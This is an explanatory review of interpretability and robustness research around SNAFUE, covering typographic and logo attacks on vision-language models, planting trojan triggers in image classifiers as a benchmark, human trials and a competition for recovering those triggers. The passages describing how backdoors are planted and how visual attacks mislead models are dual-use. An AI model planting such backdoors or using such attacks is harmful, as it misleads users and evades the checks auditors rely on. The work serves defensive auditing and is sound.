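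Logos and words can be even more effective than objects. Qraitem and colleagues extracted 87,000 graphics and pieces of text from a collection of web images and pasted them into pictures, at a tenth of the picture's size. Attacks of a single type on models such as CLIP and LLaVA succeeded up to 90% of the time, even with the masking test, and some combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. Misspelled or related words worked best, and graphics without text worked least well. Brown logos pushed models towards "brown hair", and red and white designs pushed them towards "Japan". These success rates aren't comparable with SNAFUE's, because some of the tasks had only two possible answers, such as smiling or not smiling, so every error produced the target class.

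Attacks that use written words rely on a model's ability to read, which an ImageNet classifier largely lacks. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside notes bearing a misleading word, then covered the word but not the note to make a control version. The words lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 percentage points. An early version of CLIP fell from 98% to 37%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 99% to 91%, and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 97%. The language part of a model seems to help it resist the words. Of two versions of LLaVA with the same image-processing network, the one with the larger language model scored 85% and the other 58%.

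Stronger models also lose fairly little accuracy to other irrelevant content. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to the pictures for 506 questions, many of them about mathematics or charts. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a loss of about 18 questions. The base version of Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, while the version trained to reason at length lost 4. But these details weren't selected for their effect on GPT-5. SNAFUE keeps only the most harmful photographs it tests, so a similar search on GPT-5 would probably find distractions that cause larger drops.

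None of these studies tests SNAFUE's own patches, so we don't know whether pasting a cat onto an envelope still makes a classifier label it a carton. The two kinds of flaw may well carry over differently to other models. If a bias comes from what people tend to photograph together, other models trained on similar pictures should share it, and Qraitem and colleagues found that attacks chosen for one model often worked on others. An equivalence between birds and killer whales may depend on how one network happened to develop, much as Mu and Andreas's igloo fooled some scene classifiers but not others. Someone could test this by pasting the cats and the birds into the same source pictures and showing them to several newer models. If so, the cats should fool more of the models than the birds.

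## Tests with planted flaws and the research programme behind them

Nobody has a full list of an ordinary classifier's flaws, so nobody can tell how many SNAFUE misses. Researchers can get around this by planting a flaw, such as a trojan, which makes a network give a chosen wrong answer when a particular feature, the trigger, is present. Because they know the trigger, they can tell when a tool fails to find it. Like many real flaws, planted ones don't show up on the usual test photographs.

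### Four triggers among 265,457 pictures

For the 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues planted four trojans in their ResNet18. The triggers were single pictures of a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. For each trigger, they chose a source class and a target class at random, pasted the trigger into a third of the source photographs, and relabelled those photographs as the target class. They also pasted it into one in 3,000 photographs of other classes without changing the labels, so that the network would learn the mistake only for the source class. Afterwards, each trigger caused the intended mistake on at least 92% of source photographs, while the network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

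The researchers then added the four trigger pictures to SNAFUE's candidates and ran a search for each trojan. Out of 265,457 candidates, the clownfish ranked 63rd, the strawberry 2,592nd, the green star 2,899th and the smiley face 36,106th. SNAFUE pastes only the top 300 into photographs, so the clownfish was the only trigger it pasted. Two other clownfish pictures also appeared among the five best patches, which would have helped a user recognise the clownfish as the trigger.

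In the searches for the smiley face and the green star, SNAFUE selected pictures that resembled the target class but that the filter had failed to remove. In the search for the strawberry, it selected goldfish, which have similar colours. ImageNet has a strawberry class, so the candidates should have included about 50 photographs of strawberries, and a shortage of them can't explain why SNAFUE selected goldfish instead.

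SNAFUE ranked the triggers better than its one success in four suggests. A random ordering would put a trigger at around 133,000th on average, and three of the four were in the top 1.1%. If SNAFUE had tested 3,000 candidates instead of 300, those three would have been included, and they would very likely have made the final ten because they work so reliably. This would add about 40% to the computing, based on the earlier estimate of 320,000 runs for a whole attack. Two of the three failures therefore come from the researchers' arbitrary cut-off. To reach the fourth trigger, the smiley face, a search would have to test more than 36,000 candidates.

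SNAFUE also had some help in the test. It normally uses the classifier under attack to filter out pictures of the target class. A trigger alone can make that classifier output the target class, so the filter might remove the picture that the search is meant to find. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering with a copy of the network that had no trojans. Somebody checking a network for unknown flaws won't normally have such a copy, though they might if the developer had started from a public model. The same problem can occur without trojans. If an ordinary classifier labelled pictures of cats as "printer" even without a photocopier, the standard filter would remove the cats.

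*Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the test in which two of the four triggers reached the final ten. With so few triggers, the difference between one and two could easily be luck.

### Asking people to identify the triggers

In 2022 the researchers also tried four other methods on the same trojans and judged the results by eye. None of the five reliably produced something recognisable. The researchers knew what they were looking for, which makes a vague resemblance easier to see. For the 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues showed the pictures to people who didn't know the answers.

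The researchers planted 12 trojans in a larger network, a ResNet50. Four used the same patches as before. Four used styles, where an algorithm gave the whole photograph the look of something like jellybeans or elephant skin. The other four used natural features, which are objects already in the photograph. For these, the researchers changed only the labels, for example by labelling photographs that contained a fork as "cicada". Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any photograph, and half worked only on photographs of one class.

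The patches and styles fooled the finished network on 82% to 100% of validation photographs. The natural features fooled it on only 31% to 43%, but they are probably the most realistic of the three, since networks learn similar associations from ordinary training data.

The researchers ran nine methods on every trojan and kept the ten best pictures from each. They showed each method's pictures to a separate group of 100 people, who picked which of eight options the pictures most resembled. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five most successful methods and for the combination.

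| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |
| Synthetic patches, adjusting a generator (the 2021 method) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Synthetic patches, retraining the generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualisation of the target class | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |

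Feature visualisation adjusts an image to maximise the output of one neuron, here the one for the target class. The version in the table builds its images with a small pattern-producing network. The other four methods averaged between 12% and 24%.

SNAFUE came third on average among the single methods, but its results varied widely. With its pictures, 97% of people identified the apple, 96% the sandwich, 71% the fork and 45% the donut. It did much worse on patches, at 67% for the clownfish, 34% for the smiley face, 9% for the strawberry and 4% for the green star. This is roughly what one would expect from a search through existing photographs, since apples and sandwiches appear in many of them, a drawn green star probably appears in very few, and the triggers themselves were apparently not among the candidates in the main benchmark. The strawberry is again an exception to this pattern.

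Some of SNAFUE's scores are well below chance. Nobody identified the jellybean style, which would have a probability of about one in 600,000 if everyone had guessed at random. The pictures must have led people to wrong options, which the researchers had deliberately made similar to the right one in colour or meaning. This is worse for an engineer than no information, because a convincing wrong lead takes time to check.

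The format can also make a useless method look good. TABOR, an existing method for reconstructing triggers, scored 45% on the jellybean style with pictures that looked like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect this was because the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the alternatives. The 45% was the highest score any method achieved on any style trojan, so the benchmark gives no good evidence that any of the methods can recover a style.

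The researchers also warn that twelve trojans are few and that the results may depend on details of the survey. Scores range from 0% to 100%, so a different twelve could easily change the order of the leading methods. They add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, which may make them much easier to find than ordinary flaws. With SNAFUE, trojans may instead be harder to find, because the researchers chose the classes at random and SNAFUE's natural patches rarely work between unrelated classes unless somebody has planted a weakness there.

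The researchers also tried CLIP in place of the human subjects, but it did worse. Its average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method, so they recommend human trials until something better exists.

### When the search finds the target class

Filan (2023) interviewed Casper about this work and raised a problem with the benchmark. A method that looks for whatever makes a network output "bullfrog" may produce a bullfrog. This would be correct, since the network does recognise bullfrogs, but the benchmark would count it as a failure to find the smiley face.

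SNAFUE partly addresses this with a penalty and a filter against pictures of the target class. These remove obvious bullfrogs but not everything that looks a bit like one. In the 2022 test, two of the four searches ended with pictures of that kind.

The survey suggests that the difficulty matters most when the trigger is weak. Feature visualisation has no penalty for showing the target class, yet it was the best single method for patches, which almost always fooled the network. It did much worse on natural features, which fooled the network less than half the time. When a trigger is weak, the visualisation may show the ordinary features of the class instead. But the two kinds of trigger differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

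MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Casper was a doctoral student, then ran a competition on the benchmark from September 2023 to March 2024. One challenge was to find four secret natural-feature trojans that the researchers had planted in the same network. Entrants knew the four target classes and had to name the triggers, with one guess for each and no list of options.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, list all the guesses. An entrant named Nguyen, who used SNAFUE, got one right, the spoon that made the network output "lawn mower". For "drum" the trigger was a carrot, but Nguyen guessed a barrel. For "punching bag" it was a potted plant, and Nguyen guessed boxing gloves. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags, so both guesses probably reflect what the network had learned from ordinary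 photographs and may well describe its behaviour correctly. For "coho salmon" the trigger was a chair, and Nguyen guessed a white dog, which is harder to explain.

The other four entries did better. Two found three of the triggers, and the two that found all four both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One of these, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, converts words into directions in the network's activity and measures how sensitive each class is to them. It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network is than the clean one. For the class "drum", "carrot" would rank high but "barrel" would not, because barrels should affect both networks similarly. The other entry, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, used differences between the two networks' predictions to select patches.

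This comparison largely answers Filan's objection, but it can't be made for most real flaws. If a network learned to associate cats with cartons from its original training photographs, it has no earlier version without that association. An engineer could compare it with a network trained on different photographs, but the two would also differ in many harmless ways.

One person using SNAFUE got one of four guesses right, whereas people in the survey averaged 77% on natural features. Four guesses by one person are too few to establish how good SNAFUE is, but much of the gap probably arises because survey participants chose from eight options. Recognising a carrot on a list is easier than thinking of one, and people searching for an unknown flaw don't have a list that is sure to include it.

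### The record in the 2024 competition

The main challenge was to beat the 49% that people had achieved with all nine methods together. Yun and colleagues did so and set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the method that retrains an image generator. The generator learns to produce patches that fool the trojaned network without resembling the target class. Yun and colleagues trained it several times and chose the most effective patches from all runs. For natural features, they also checked whether the network classified a patch as something the trojan had made it confuse with the target.

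FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, came second. It makes a rough adversarial patch, uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and gives both to a diffusion model, which generates a clearer picture. A blurry shape that CLIP describes as a fork becomes a realistic fork. This helps the viewer if the description is right, but a wrong description would produce an equally realistic picture of the wrong thing. TextCAVs came third. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation, which came fourth, puts few constraints on its images so that they don't look more sensible than what the network has learned. Tagade and Rumbelow found that the ordinary features of a class still tended to crowd out the trojan.

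From the benchmark and the competition, Casper and colleagues conclude that several methods can help people find all the patch and natural-feature trojans. Style trojans remained hard to find. The record-setting method builds on the same 2021 work as SNAFUE but generates its own images instead of searching for photographs. The later progress on this benchmark therefore came from synthetic patches, which SNAFUE uses only as a step towards natural ones. The main advantage of a natural patch is that a person can be more confident that the visible object is what fools the network, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

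### Interpretability for engineers

Casper explained the thinking behind these tests in a series of blog posts, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He argues that researchers should judge interpretability tools as engineers would, by whether they help with practical jobs such as finding and fixing faults. Planting a trojan in a network is one way to catch explanations of it that sound convincing but are wrong.

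The 2023 benchmark shows why he thought such tests necessary. Besides the nine methods for constructing pictures, it covered 16 attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a given picture that most influence the network's answer. Casper and colleagues gave these methods pictures that already contained a trigger patch and measured how well the highlighted area matched it. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector. Only one consistently did: occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another and records how the output changes.

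How poor these results look depends partly on the measure. The first version of the benchmark used the average pixel-by-pixel difference between the highlighted map and the true one. On that measure, most methods scored better than the edge detector but worse than a blank map, which is right nearly everywhere because a patch covers only about 8% of the picture. The final version used correlation instead. Occlusion stood out on both measures.

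Another of Casper's themes is that research on adversarial attacks and research on interpretability belong together. An attack that a person can understand is also an explanation, because it shows which feature leads to which mistake. A correct explanation should in turn let someone design an attack, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball and the whale. The benchmark results give this view some support, because SNAFUE and the two most successful single methods all came from research on attacks. But the benchmark suits these methods particularly well, because every trojan is a feature that causes a chosen wrong answer, which is also what targeted attacks are designed to find.

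Casper and colleagues also argue that engineers need several methods rather than one, but their evidence is mixed. People shown the pictures from all nine methods averaged 49%, but the best single method already reached 47%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Taking the most successful method for each trojan gives stronger support, with an average of 72%. That figure is too optimistic, because it chooses the methods after seeing the results and includes some lucky scores on style trojans. Still, the methods clearly succeed on different trojans, and the hard part is knowing which results to trust when they conflict.

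SNAFUE contributes little to that 72%. It was the best single method for only one trojan, the apple, where it led by one percentage point. The reason to use it alongside the other methods would have to be something the survey didn't measure, such as how well its photographs confirm a guess based on a synthetic patch.

Casper also wants tools to help fix the faults they find. The 2022 paper proposes using SNAFUE's patched pictures to retrain the classifier, or to locate and edit the parts of the network responsible for a mistake, but it tests neither. It also suggests a version for language models that would search for natural phrases that cause failures. Casper's MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), starts from the SNAFUE paper's concern that test sets miss some problems and reinforce others.

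Casper's later research focuses more on repair and prevention. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), he and three co-authors try to remove trojans without finding the triggers. During training, they disturb the network's internal activity in whatever way most harms its performance, and teach it to give the right answer regardless. This avoids the step where SNAFUE most often failed, but the engineer doesn't learn what the flaw was.

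*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and many co-authors, applies the argument to policy. It argues that outside auditors need to do more than send a system questions and read its answers. They could run stronger attacks and use interpretability tools if they had access to the weights and internal activity, and they would know better where to look if they had information about how the developer built the system.

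By 2025 Casper was also working on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from a language model's training data. The model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it that material, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.
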